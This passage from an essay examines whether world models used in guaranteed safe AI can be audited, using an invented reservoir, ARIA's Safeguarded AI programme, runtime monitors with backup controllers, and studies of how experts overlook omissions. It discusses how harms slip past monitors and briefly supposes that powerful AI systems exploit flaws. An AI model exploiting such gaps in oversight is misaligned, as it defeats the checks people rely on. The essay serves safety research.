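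Defenders of the framework have also suggested a shortcut. A virus must enter a cell before it can infect anyone. Modellers could pair each protein the virus codes for with each protein on the surface of human cells, and model the interaction on a patch of membrane with a radius of about 100 nanometres. If no viral protein can open a way in, the virus cannot infect a person, whatever happens in the other 36 trillion cells. The test would wrongly reject some helpful gene therapies, a drawback its defenders accept.

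This is a good answer to the claim that modellers must simulate everything. But a virus is only one of the two ways Dickson lists that a DNA sequence might cause harm. In the other, someone uses CRISPR, a gene-editing tool, to insert the sequence directly into a human cell's DNA. Such a sequence needs no viral protein to get in, so it could pass the test and still do harm. The shortcut makes the problem manageable by replacing a broad harm with a narrow one, so auditors have to notice what the narrow one excludes. A reader can notice the omission here because both the test and the alternative are written down.

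Missing data about initial conditions are less of an obstacle than Dickson suggests. Omohundro points out that modellers can often prove limits on a system's behaviour without simulating it. His example is a mass on a spring, which obeys

m d²x/dt² = −kx

where x is the distance from the resting point, m the mass and k the stiffness of the spring. It follows that the energy E = ½mv² + ½kx², where v is the speed, never changes, so the mass can never be further than √(2E/k) from its resting point. Anyone who knows an upper limit on the energy can calculate an upper limit on the distance, for all time, without knowing where the mass started.

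But the proof assumes that nothing else pushes the mass. If a child pushes it, the energy rises and the limit fails, and there is no way to see this from the equation. Proofs of this kind can still hold when the starting point is unknown, but not when the model omits a cause.

Omohundro also argues, more ambitiously, that by Gödel's completeness theorem any safety property a system really has also has a formal proof. But the theorem guarantees a proof from a given set of axioms only for statements that hold in every situation satisfying those axioms. Here the axioms are the world model. Even if the dam is harmless to fish, there is no proof of this until someone adds axioms about fish, because a river full of dead fish also satisfies the equations about level, release, flow and power.

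A programmer arguing with Omohundro gave a software example of why a program's side effects on everything it might touch are harder to verify than its own actions. A program can come with a proof that it will never run two motors in opposite directions at once. It is much harder to prove that the program will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server, because the proof would need a model that includes the server and its bug.

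Omohundro's main reason for wanting proofs still holds despite these objections. He thinks that a complex system without a proof of safety is very likely to be unsafe, and that powerful AI systems will find and exploit whatever flaws it has. That is a reason to prove as much as possible, but it gives no reason to expect that the people who write the axioms will account for side effects such as those on the fish.

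### The people downstream

People may be the hardest things to model. Dickson gives the example of a chatbot that might spread misinformation. A user could post its answer online, put it in a political speech or email it to a stranger, so the designers can't tell in advance whose minds they would need to model.

Robert Worden centres his argument in *AI and World Models* on this point. He writes that the unforeseen consequences of AI affect human society as much as the physical world, though people usually imagine a world model as something like a physics engine. A world model meant to veto harmful actions therefore has to predict what people will do.

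The reservoir's flood limit shows how easily a model can leave people out. The operators chose 400 cubic metres per second based on where the houses stood at the time. If the dam then prevents small floods for ten years, families may build closer to the water, where a flow of 300 is enough to flood them, even though the model still predicts the flow correctly.

Worden doubts that existing theories of society can fill the gap, because they compare poorly with theories in natural science. Physicists can state fairly precisely where a theory holds, as when they restrict Newton's mechanics to speeds far below that of light. A good physical theory also explains many more bits of data than it takes to write the theory down, a comparison Worden calls the "Bayesian balance". With some exceptions, such as chaotic systems, it predicts what will happen and how uncertain the prediction is. Worden argues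 that social theories have fuzzy boundaries and that researchers seldom compare them systematically with large amounts of data. Even a good social theory would probably imply that human behaviour is unpredictable.

A hydrologist can check the water balance against gauge records and well-tested physics, but someone checking an equation for where families will build their houses has much less to go on besides her own opinion. The argument's second step comes closest to being true in cases like this.

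Worden also offers a more hopeful reading, in which a Bayesian model could hold many social theories at once and spread its probabilities widely, making the system more cautious about which actions it allows. At the dam, uncertainty about how many families will move would lower the flow limit. As in Bengio's proposal, though, at least one of the theories has to include the harm. Too much uncertainty is also a problem, because a system that blocks any action that might upset people might never open the gates, and keeping the water in the lake has consequences too.

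Worden wants engineers to build world models with conventional software so that they can prove things about them, so he is not arguing against readable models. He discusses proposals by Yoshua Bengio and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rather than guaranteed safe AI. His argument makes the auditors' job bigger but gives no reason to think it useless.

### How many omissions survive

The critics are right that some omissions will survive any audit. The claim that auditing only moves omissions is much stronger, because it implies that auditing doesn't reduce their number.

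Auditors can find things they did not already believe, which is one reason to doubt this argument. Suppose the hydrologist compares the water balance with the lake's records and finds that about 170,000 cubic metres of water go missing every day, or roughly two cubic metres per second. She will now look for a leak under the dam, even if she had never suspected one. So the second step of the argument is false for omitted causes that show up in the records. It is closer to true for omitted effects, such as low oxygen, and for rare causes, such as landslides.

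Even where auditors have only their existing beliefs to go on, the result depends on how far those beliefs overlap with the modellers'. The probability that a harm gets past both is

P(both miss it) = P(model misses it) × P(auditors miss it | model misses it)

Auditing makes no difference only if auditors miss every harm that the model misses. Suppose the model misses 60 harms out of 100. If the auditors trained alongside the modellers, they may miss 95 per cent of those, leaving 57 undetected. If they come from other fields and miss 60 per cent, 36 go undetected. These numbers are invented, and the two sides would have to measure the real ones to settle the matter. Experiments on how often people notice omissions can help estimate the share that auditors miss. The argument from premises cannot, because its validity doesn't depend on how many harms go undetected.

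The certificate in the fourth step could make things worse than the critics' conclusion suggests. Suppose an audit cuts the expected unmodeled harm at each dam by a third. If the company then hands the planner twice as many dams because of the certificate, the total expected harm rises by a third, since 2 × ⅔ = 4⁄3. Harm could also rise at a single dam if the operators stopped counting fish because they had a proof. For auditing to reduce harm overall, finding omissions must prevent more harm than people cause by taking new risks because of the certificate.

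## The case for auditing only within a bounded and monitored domain

The power company can limit where a certificate applies so that it doesn't encourage new risks. Auditors might approve the reservoir model for one dam, and only while the lake's surface is between 650 and 680 metres above sea level and no more than 500 cubic metres of water flows in per second. Outside those ranges, the certificate lapses and the planner has to give up control of the gates. Many safety engineers favour arrangements like this because they think an audited model is worth having where its operating domain is narrow, documented and monitored, and worth much less elsewhere.

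Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, explains part of the reason by distinguishing prediction, which estimates what will probably happen next, from assurance, which builds justified confidence that a system will stay acceptably safe in its intended context. Zou gives the example of a self-driving car that engineers have validated for certain weather and sensing conditions. On the road, the car has to keep checking that those conditions still hold, and work out what follows if visibility drops or a sensor becomes unreliable. A model can predict traffic very well without containing any statement of those conditions. Yu (2026), in the review *Towards Safe World Models*, also warns against inferring safety from predictive accuracy alone, since errors in sensing, memory or planning can lead to unsafe decisions too.

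This kind of auditing mostly uses long-standing tools. *The Safety of Autonomy A Systematic Approach* argues that established principles, such as searching for single points of failure, still apply to autonomous systems, but that engineers must add to their methods because these systems work without human control, in complex surroundings, and towards goals that people have only partly defined.

### Tracing a hazard through a causal model

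*Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos, Shahbeigi Roudposhti and colleagues, 2026) proposes a type of world model designed for assurance. This model describes the conditions under which a system can operate safely, including conditions in the environment, in the context of use and inside the system itself. The reservoir model describes the lake and the river but assumes that the gauges work. A Structural Causal World Model could also include the state of the gauges.

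The model is built on structural equations like those that describe the reservoir. To these it adds symbolic constraints, which state what must never happen, and probabilities for whatever is uncertain. People can read the result and a computer can check it. Zou and colleagues illustrate the method with examples from autonomous driving, where they use it to analyse hazards and derive safety requirements. An invented model with two equations is enough to show how such tracing can work:

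s = vt + v²/(2a)

D = min(120, V)

Here s is the distance the car needs to stop from speed v, t is the delay before it brakes, and a is its deceleration. D is the greatest distance at which its camera can detect a stopped vehicle, which is 120 metres in clear weather, or the visibility V if fog reduces V below 120 metres. The constraint is s ≤ D.

An engineer works backwards from the crash. The car hits a stopped vehicle if its stopping distance, s, exceeds the distance at which the camera detects the vehicle, D. She can trace a long s to high speed or to wet roads, which reduce deceleration, and a short D to fog or the camera. With a delay of one second and a deceleration of 6 m/s² on a dry road, a car travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) needs 77 metres to stop, so it is safe in clear weather but not in fog that cuts visibility to 60 metres.

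The same equations give requirements for the car and its camera. In that fog, the car must slow to about 21 metres per second, or to about 16 if a wet road halves its deceleration. The camera must detect a stopped vehicle from at least 77 metres away when the car is travelling at 25 metres per second.

The equations need to be causal for this to work. Drawing on the computer scientist Judea Pearl, Zou points out that predicting what is likely to happen differs from working out what would happen if somebody changed the conditions. Human drivers slow down in fog, so their accident records mix the danger of fog with the benefit of slowing down. A planner that learned from those records but didn't slow down in fog could have far more crashes than it predicted. If the equations have separate terms for speed and visibility, an engineer can lower one while holding the other fixed.

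But the tracing can only find hazards that have a path through the model, and neither equation has a term for mud on the lens. On a clear day, a muddy camera might detect nothing beyond 40 metres, and the car would still drive at 25 metres per second because V is large. An engineer who reads the second equation has a decent chance of asking what else could shorten D, which is a real advantage over a neural network, but the method depends on her asking. Zou and colleagues give examples of the method but don't measure whether engineers who use it overlook fewer hazards. They also propose using the models for monitoring during operation, to counteract the AI's remaining insufficiencies.

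### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. For example, a working camera may fail to detect a white lorry against a bright sky. The standard calls protection against such hazards "safety of the intended functionality".

It divides driving scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. The same grid works for the reservoir, shown here at a time when the engineers know about the spillway but have not thought about temperature.

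| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A dry week with the lake at 660 metres | A wet week with the lake at the crest of the spillway |
| **Unknown** | Geese settling on the lake | Cold releases in August |

Engineers analyse and test the known unsafe scenarios, then change the design or restrict the domain until the risk is acceptable. They must search for the unknown ones, for example with long test drives or simulations with randomly varied conditions. Each discovery moves a scenario into the top row. The standard requires evidence that the remaining risk is acceptably low, but not proof that the bottom right-hand box is empty, which would be impossible to give.

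Restricting the domain can also remove harms that nobody has discovered. If the company shuts its turbines every August for maintenance, the cold August releases stop, even though no one at the company has heard of the perch. This is the best argument for a narrow domain, because it doesn't rely on anybody noticing the omission. But this protection is largely a matter of luck, because people choose restrictions with known harms in mind. A lower limit on the lake level, set to protect the town, might do nothing for the perch.

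The standard's methods suit cars better than dams in one respect. A test driver notices immediately when the car hits something, but the reservoir's engineers could run many trial releases without learning that any had killed fish. Searching for unknown scenarios is therefore better at finding omitted causes, which disturb something the engineers already monitor, than omitted effects.

Machine learning adds the difficulty that nobody writes down exactly what the system should do in each scenario. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, addresses this with four categories of evidence and a way to combine them in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. An audit of the world model would be one part of such a case.

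### The Safeguarded AI programme

The Safeguarded AI programme, the largest public attempt to put guaranteed safe AI into practice, has moved towards narrower domains. The UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backs it with £59 million. Its first director, David Dalrymple, was also lead author on the guaranteed safe AI paper. Under its original thesis, from early 2024, the programme aimed to show that frontier AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical domains under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build consensus for deploying powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper", which lets an action through once a verifier has approved it.

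The plan had three parts: tools for modelling and verification, machine learning to use those tools, and applications. By April 2025, nine teams across the UK were working on the applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

In November 2025 ARIA abandoned the machine-learning part and moved the £18 million to the tools. Dalrymple explained in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that many of the abilities the programme needed would soon arrive without its help. He had already thought it more likely than not that none of the applicants for the next phase would succeed.

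ARIA then cancelled a planned second call for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls something physical, according to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*. Existing projects continue to their scheduled end. In one of them, a team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes. Such interviews are a natural way to find omissions, since a warehouse manager knows things that a modeller would not think to ask about.

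Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as director. In the new thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann gives two reasons for the change in approach: AI had progressed faster than expected, and timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The programme now starts with cybersecurity. An earlier American programme had shown that formally verified components, such as the seL4 microkernel (the small core of an operating system), could withstand sustained attack by expert testers, even aboard a manned helicopter. Formal verification used to take enormous labour, which AI may now reduce.

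Ammann still hopes to reach physical systems as the tools mature, and her list of possible applications includes water and wastewater operations. For ecological models, where the causal structure is uncertain, she suggests that verifiers may need to check consistency instead of correctness. That is a significant concession for anyone who cares about the perch, because a consistent model of the river can still omit the fish.

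The thesis acknowledges that as machines take over the search for proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people then have to understand and audit with care. This resembles the critics' charge that verification only moves the problem, but Ammann treats it as a reason to build better tools that show auditors edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Concentration helps if auditors can spend a month on twenty pages of assumptions instead of skimming a million lines of code, though it helps least with effects that those pages omit.

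ARIA has since put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects, with goals ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. In the funding call on its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA asks for machine-checked proofs of key security properties under clearly stated threat models and assumptions.

ARIA does not give the impossibility of auditing world models of physical systems as a reason for the change, so the change is weak evidence against auditing them. But it postpones better evidence, because Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall, which will reveal little about side effects in a river.

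### How a monitor hands over control

For systems that act in the physical world, Ammann describes a combination of three components: a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller. A runtime monitor checks during operation that observations still agree with the model. At the reservoir, the planner is the main controller, and the arrangement could work like this:

1. Before operation starts, the auditors write down the domain, such as the ranges for lake level and inflow.
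2. Every hour, the world model predicts a range for the next reading of each gauge. It might predict that the lake will rise by between 1 and 4 centimetres.
3. The monitor compares each reading with its range and checks that conditions are still inside the domain.
4. If the readings miss their ranges too often, or conditions leave the domain, the monitor takes the gates away from the planner.
5. The backup controller runs the gates by a simple rule that engineers understand well.
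6. Engineers look for the cause before they let the planner resume.

The fourth step involves a trade-off between false alarms and delay. If each range covers 99 per cent of readings when the model is right, one gauge will produce about seven misses by chance in the 744 hours of August. Requiring three misses in a row would almost eliminate these false alarms if the misses were independent, but it would also delay the response to a real fault by two hours.

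*Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) proposes checking whether current evidence still supports the model's premises. If it does not, the system can respond without a handover by revising the model, gathering more data, deferring the decision or declining to act. The world model passes its predictions and unresolved premises to a separate safety filter, which accepts, changes or rejects the proposed action under its own assumptions.

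The backup also has to take over while it can still prevent the harm. Defenders of guaranteed safe AI recommend the black-box simplex architecture, in which the verifier proves only that the backup could still return the system to safety after the planner's next move or two. It does not have to prove that the planner is safe all month.

Suppose the reservoir's domain allows for storms in which 500 cubic metres per second flow in for three days. The backup can release 390 without exceeding the flow limit at the town, so the lake gains 110 cubic metres per second. Over three days that comes to about 28.5 million cubic metres, so the lake needs at least that much free space whenever the backup takes over.

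The planner now proposes to release only 100 cubic metres per second today. If a storm begins this morning, the lake will gain 34.6 million cubic metres by tomorrow, and the backup will then need another 28.5 million cubic metres of free space. The verifier therefore lets the planner proceed only if the lake has 63.1 million cubic metres free. If it has less, the backup takes over at once, and yesterday's check ensures that it still has the 28.5 million it needs. None of this requires anyone to understand the planner or predict what it will do next week.

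### Harms that get past the monitor

A monitor can only compare the model's predictions with the measurements someone takes, so the reservoir's gauges will give no warning as the river gets colder. More accurate probabilities would not help. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* notes that calibration alone, which adjusts predicted probabilities to match observed frequencies, cannot fix structural faults in a model.

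A thermometer would help, but only if somebody thought to measure temperature. Measuring outcomes is more promising than measuring suspected causes. A yearly fish count can reveal a problem whose cause is unknown, be it temperature, oxygen or disease, though somebody still has to decide that fish are worth counting.

Some harms appear too late for a monitor to prevent them. Cold water kills the youngest perch, which few people ever see. If perch take four years to reach the size that anglers catch, the catch will not begin to fall until the fourth year, after several more generations of young fish have died. An annual count of adults would lag about as much. Similarly, families build closer to a river after years without floods, a slow change that no gauge at the dam records.

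The backup can also cause unmodeled harm. If it releases 390 cubic metres per second through the deep intakes, it will chill the river at least as badly as the planner did. Engineers call the backup safe because it keeps the lake and the flow within limits, but they judge its safety with the same model, which omits temperature.

The backup may also fail once the system leaves the domain, even if the monitor detects the departure. A monitor can detect a storm that brings 600 cubic metres per second, but the calculation for the backup assumed no more than 500. Three days of the larger storm would require about 54 million cubic metres of free space, nearly twice what the check guarantees, so the lake could overflow even though the alarm sounded correctly.

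Something like this happened at Vajont, where the operators had noticed the danger and were already lowering the lake when the slope gave way. Their scale model and their response relied on the same mistaken assumption about the size of the slide.

### Why a guaranteed system would need a monitor

Hatfield-Dodds, who calls formal verification overrated, thinks runtime monitoring is an excellent idea, but he adds that it would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. If the proof shows that the town will stay dry, there should be nothing to watch for. On this view, the advocates of guaranteed safe AI show that they don't believe their own claim when they plan for monitors.

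Monitoring is consistent with a guarantee, because the guarantee holds only relative to the model. The monitor looks for signs that the world has stopped behaving as the model allows. Similarly, an engineer who has proved that a bridge can carry 40 tonnes may still put a weighbridge in front of it to catch heavier vehicles. Dalrymple and colleagues also caution that the designers' assumptions may hold only part of the time.

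That answers the charge of inconsistency, but the charge contains a fair point about how much a proof is worth. Leaving aside floods in which the monitor and backup both do their jobs, the chance of a flood is at most

P(flood | model holds) + P(model fails) × P(monitor or backup fails | model fails)

The first term is 0.0001, the figure on the certificate. If the model has a 2 per cent chance of failing in August, and the monitor and backup together deal with nine in ten such failures, the total is 0.0001 + 0.02 × 0.1, or 0.0021. Without a monitor, the bound would be 0.0201, so the monitor makes it almost ten times smaller. But 0.0021 is still 21 times the certificate's figure, and nearly all of it comes from two numbers that nobody has proved, so a company that advertised 0.0001 as the chance of a flood would be misleading the town.

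For floods, engineers can estimate those two numbers by counting how often the model has failed and how often the backup has worked. The formula has no equivalent numbers for the perch, because neither the specification nor the monitor covers the fish.

### Estimating how much remains unknown

A monitored system produces a record of anomalies, and the record carries some information about surprises still to come. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a method for extracting it during their wartime work on codebreaking, and Good published it in 1953. Suppose the reservoir's engineers have collected 200 anomaly reports and sorted them by type, such as a stuck gate, a gauge blocked by ice or a sudden inflow from a tributary. Twelve of the types appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next report will be of a new type is

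P(new type) ≈ N₁ / N = 12 / 200 = 6 per cent

where N₁ is the number of types seen exactly once and N is the number of reports.

This works because we can set aside each report in turn and check whether its type would have been new to someone who had read only the other 199. That is true of the 12 reports, out of 200, whose type appears nowhere else in the record. The estimate is rough. If another ten types appeared exactly twice, a standard approximation would give a 95 per cent interval of about 0.5 to 11.5 per cent.

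Engineers can use the figure to decide how far to trust a domain. If it falls from 6 per cent to 1 per cent over several years, that suggests the reports have become familiar. If it jumps after the company installs a new planner, that planner may be taking the reservoir into situations the old one avoided.

The method assumes that each report is an independent draw from the same unchanging mix of types. That assumption can fail if a storm produces forty related reports in a night, or if the climate, the planner or the way staff write reports changes. The result also depends on how finely the engineers divide reports into types. If they split "gauge failure" into six faults, they may create several types that appear only once, which would raise the estimate even though nothing about the dam has changed.

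The estimate also does not measure how serious the next new type will be. A duck nesting on a sensor and a crack in the dam would count equally towards the 6 per cent.

Most importantly for side effects, the method estimates the chance that an anomaly reported by people or instruments will be of a new type, so it does not cover harms that are never reported. If the perch die every August and nobody counts them, none of the 200 reports will be about fish, and the estimate will still be 6 per cent.

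## Can auditors notice what a model leaves out?

If nobody reports the dead perch, an auditor has to look at the model's four variables and realize that it needs a fifth. In the 1970s, psychologists tested people on a similar task, using a diagram of reasons a car might not start.

### The car that won't start

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) gave three groups of students fault trees for a car that won't start. The first group's tree had six named branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, the engine and mischief. The second group's tree left out the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and the third group's left out the battery, fuel and engine branches. Every tree also had a branch for "all other problems", and the instructions warned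 that the named branches probably didn't cover everything. The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

Students with the full tree put 7.8 failures under "other" and 39.0 under the three branches that the second group couldn't see. If the second group had allowed for what was missing, they would have put about 46.8 under "other". They put 14.0. The experimenters later repeated the test with professional mechanics who had about 15 years' experience on average. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the averages:

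| Group and missing branches | "Other", full tree | "Other", pruned tree | "Other" with full allowance for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students; starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8 | 14.0 | 46.8 |
| Students; battery, fuel, engine | 7.8 | 22.7 | 61.1 |
| Mechanics; starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0 | 21.5 | 44.1 |

People attributed most of the failures from the missing branches to the branches they could still see. In the second group, for example, the battery's share rose from 26.4% to 43.2%. In another study, people with pruned trees also judged that a car was less likely to fail to start. This suggests that a model with parts missing can make the system it describes look safer, which is bad for auditing.

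Slovic and colleagues concluded that the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the gaps as the students, but the mechanics did somewhat better than that suggests. With the same branches missing, the students moved 6.2 of the 39.0 missing failures to "other", or 16 per cent, while the mechanics moved 15.5 of 38.1, or 41 per cent. Only 29 mechanics took part, so some of this difference may be chance. But *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still didn't adjust completely. Expertise probably helps, but the mechanics still left more than half of the missing failures unaccounted for.

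The experimenters did not ask anyone to name the missing branches. A mechanic who put 21 failures under "other" might have immediately said "ignition" if asked what the tree left out. The results therefore apply more directly to an auditor who signs a statement that the model's omissions are negligible than to one who has an afternoon to list them.

*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three explanations for the effect: availability, ambiguity and credibility. Each suggests a different remedy. If causes that aren't on the page don't come to mind, auditors should think about the dam before they see the model. If people are unsure which branch a fault belongs to, the modellers should define their terms better. If people trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important, the company should tell its auditors to expect gaps.

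Slovic and colleagues also collected cases in which experts overlooked a danger, and these illustrate several defects that a world model can have. Farmers and governments used the insecticide DDT widely before scientists had considered its side effects, which is an example of an omitted effect. The designers of the DC-10 airliner didn't realize that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital controls, which is an example of a missing link. Dams and levees made floods rarer but encouraged people to build on the flood plain, much as families move closer to the river in the invented reservoir example, and the average yearly loss ended up larger than before the dams existed.

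These cases show that experts miss things, but not how often, because nobody collects the dangers that experts noticed in time. They do suggest caution when an expert is confident that nothing is missing. Before the Teton Dam in Idaho collapsed in 1976, its engineers were certain that they had solved the problems that arose during construction. In the same year, two researchers asked seven internationally known geotechnical engineers how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each engineer gave a range meant to have a 50 per cent chance of containing the answer, but none of the seven ranges contained it. If the ranges had been well judged and the errors independent, the chance of all seven missing would have been 1 in 128.

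### What people do with a transparent model

A fault tree is only a list, but a world model also has equations. The case for auditing assumes that people who can read those equations will catch more mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested a version of this assumption in four experiments with 3,800 people.

The participants predicted the prices of New York apartments with help from a statistical model. Some could see the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. For some the model used two features of each apartment, floor area and number of bathrooms, and for others it used eight. Everyone saw all eight features, whether or not the model used them. The rounded predictions were identical in every version, so any difference in people's behavior came from how the experimenters presented the model.

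The first experiment ended with two unusual apartments that had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's predictions for both were far too high. People who could see the model's formula were worse at correcting these predictions. People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at anticipating the model's predictions, so the formula was not too hard to follow, but seeing it did not make people better at noticing the model's errors. The result held in a second experiment, in which the researchers scaled the prices down to match the rest of the country.

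Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that this happens because too much information distracts people from what is odd about a case, and their other two experiments give some support to that explanation. In the third, participants made their own estimate before they saw the model, and those shown the formula corrected its mistakes better than those shown the formula in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants read a note saying that the apartments were unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared for them. The fourth experiment is stronger evidence because it compared randomly assigned groups, while the improvement in the third is a comparison between separate experiments.

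A hydrologist with three weeks to check a model might do better than an online participant paid $2.50 to price apartments. The participants also could not repair the formula, as an auditor could. But the experiments count against a weaker form of oversight, in which an operator looks at each day's plan next to the model's equations and decides whether it seems right. Showing the operator the equations could make her less likely to spot a strange plan.

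### Seven teams at one ammonia plant

The European project ASSURANCE tested professionals on a task closer to a real audit. Between 1998 and 2001, seven teams of risk analysts from six countries each analysed the same ammonia storage plant. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes the plant, which had a refrigerated tank that held 15,000 tonnes, ten pressurized tanks, a pipeline, a truck station and a river terminal for ships.

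According to *ASSURANCE* (Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou, 2000), the teams looked for hazards in different ways. Some started from an accident and worked back to its possible causes, some asked what would follow if each valve or pump failed, and others worked through checklists based on past accidents. A decade earlier, an exercise with eleven teams had produced very large differences that its organizers could not trace to their sources.

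This time, the teams chose scenarios that "differ substantially in detail", but every team identified the most important hazardous events. That is the best evidence here that trained people can find what matters in a complicated system. The teams also mostly agreed on which scenarios were the most and least probable, apart from one team that didn't calculate probabilities.

The teams' numbers agreed much less. For a break between a truck and its unloading arm, the estimates ranged from about once in 480 years to once in 6.7 million years. Some of the variation came from different databases of failure rates, but some came from omissions. Teams that agreed a pipe might burst considered different causes, and some left out valves, flanges and pumps when they calculated how often a pipeline would break. A company deciding which pipe to inspect first could tolerate these omissions, but a verifier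 that has to show that a flood has a probability below 0.0001 could not, because a missing cause might change the answer a thousandfold.

The exercise could reveal that a team had missed a hazard only if another team had found it, because nobody had a complete list of the plant's hazards to check against. Lauridsen and colleagues say they could describe differences in completeness but hardly measure them. The teams also shared most of their information, since they made one visit to the site, worked from the same documents and received the same answers to their questions. This made the comparison fair, but a hazard missing from the documents could easily have been missing from all seven analyses.

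The teams also shared a definition of harm. Both of the main risk measures they calculated count human deaths. They considered how much ammonia would dissolve in the water if a ship's tank burst, but only as a step towards predicting the poisonous cloud. Ammonia also poisons fish, and even perfect agreement among the seven teams about that plant would not have shown what a spill would do to the river.

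### Why extra auditors find less than expected

Software engineers have tried to guard against one programmer's mistakes with N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately and a computer runs all the versions and follows the majority. If each program fails once in 1,000 runs and the failures are independent, a given pair will fail together only once in a million runs. The method was expensive, but Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that people are trying it again now that language models have made extra versions cheap.

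The calculation assumes independence, which Knight and Leveson tested in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. The programs read simulated radar echoes and determined whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran every version on a million more tests and compared the answers with those of a twenty-eighth program that had already passed several million.

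Six of the students' programs never failed, and even the worst gave the right answer more than 99 per cent of the time. If programs with these failure rates had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on fewer than 130 of the million tests. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 tests, including two tests on which eight programs failed.

About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs, and students at universities on opposite coasts who had never met made the same mistakes. One of these mistakes was an omission. The program had to decide whether three points lay on a straight line, and some students checked the angle at one of the points. The points are in line if that angle is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student checked for only one of these values. The specification did not cause the shared faults, and inexperience alone did not explain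 them, since the most experienced real-time programmer in the group also shared several faults with others.

Knight and Leveson offer two possible explanations. Some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or compilers and tests may catch the mistakes peculiar to one person and leave the ones people share. Similarly, the reservoir engineers' own checks could remove individual mistakes from a world model but leave the omissions that their whole profession tends to make. The experiment shows that adding versions may help less than the simple calculation predicts. However, it covered a single small problem, and Knight and Leveson stress that it doesn't show N-version programming to be useless.

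A little algebra explains why, even if auditors never speak to each other. Let q be the probability that an auditor with a certain training misses a given omission. Two such auditors both miss it with probability q². Over all the omissions in a model,

average of q² = (average of q)² + variance of q

The first term on the right is what people expect two independent auditors to both miss. The variance is zero only if every omission is equally hard to notice. Otherwise, it adds to the number of omissions that both auditors miss.

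Suppose a large river model omits 100 things, 50 about water and 50 about living creatures. A hydrologist misses each water omission with probability 0.3 and each of the others with probability 0.9, so on average she misses 60 of the 100. Five such hydrologists would together miss about 30, nearly all of them about living creatures. They would miss only about 8 if all the omissions were equally hard to notice, since 0.6⁵ is roughly 0.08. A hydrologist working with a biologist, who misses water omissions with probability 0.9 and the others with probability 0.3, would do slightly better than the five hydrologists. The chance that both miss any particular omission is 0.3 × 0.9, so together they would miss 27 on average. These probabilities are invented, but two auditors from different fields will do better than five from the same one whenever their weaknesses differ enough.

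### Estimating how many omissions are left

If two auditors work separately, the company can also estimate how many omissions they both missed. The method is called capture-recapture, and biologists use it to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and see what share of the next catch is marked. In an audit, the omissions the first auditor finds are the marked fish, and the second auditor's list is the next catch.

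Suppose auditor A finds 12 omissions in the reservoir model, auditor B finds 10, and 8 are on both lists. B found 8 of A's 12, or two-thirds. If B finds two-thirds of all the omissions, then her 10 must be two-thirds of the total:

N ≈ (n_A × n_B) / n_AB = (12 × 10) / 8 = 15

Here N is the total number of omissions, n_A and n_B are the lengths of the two lists, and n_AB is the number on both. The auditors found 12 + 10 − 8 = 14 different omissions, so by this estimate they missed one.

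This assumes that B is just as likely to notice something that A missed as something that A found. Suppose the model has 15 further omissions, all about living creatures, that neither auditor could have noticed. The true total would then be 30, with 16 still to be found, but the two lists would be the same. The company could not tell from them that it had found fewer than half of the omissions.

The large river model shows how wrong the estimate can be. The table uses the probabilities above to compare a pair of hydrologists with a pair made up of a hydrologist and a biologist.

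| | Two hydrologists | Hydrologist and biologist |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions each auditor finds | 40 | 40 |
| Omissions on both lists | 25 | 7 |
| Different omissions found | 55 | 73 |
| Estimated total | 64 | 229 |
| Estimated to remain | 9 | 156 |
| Actually remaining | 45 | 27 |

The hydrologists agree because they notice the same things, so the formula estimates that little is left to find. The mixed pair finds more but agrees less, so the formula greatly overestimates what remains. A company that judged its audits by this estimate would choose the hydrologists, even though they find less.

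The estimate of how many omissions remain is still useful if the company knows which way it is likely to err. When the auditors have similar training, the estimate is likely to be too low, so an estimate of 20 is a good reason to keep looking, and even an estimate of one is a poor reason to stop. More generally, agreement between auditors is less reassuring when their backgrounds are similar.

### Audits designed to find omissions

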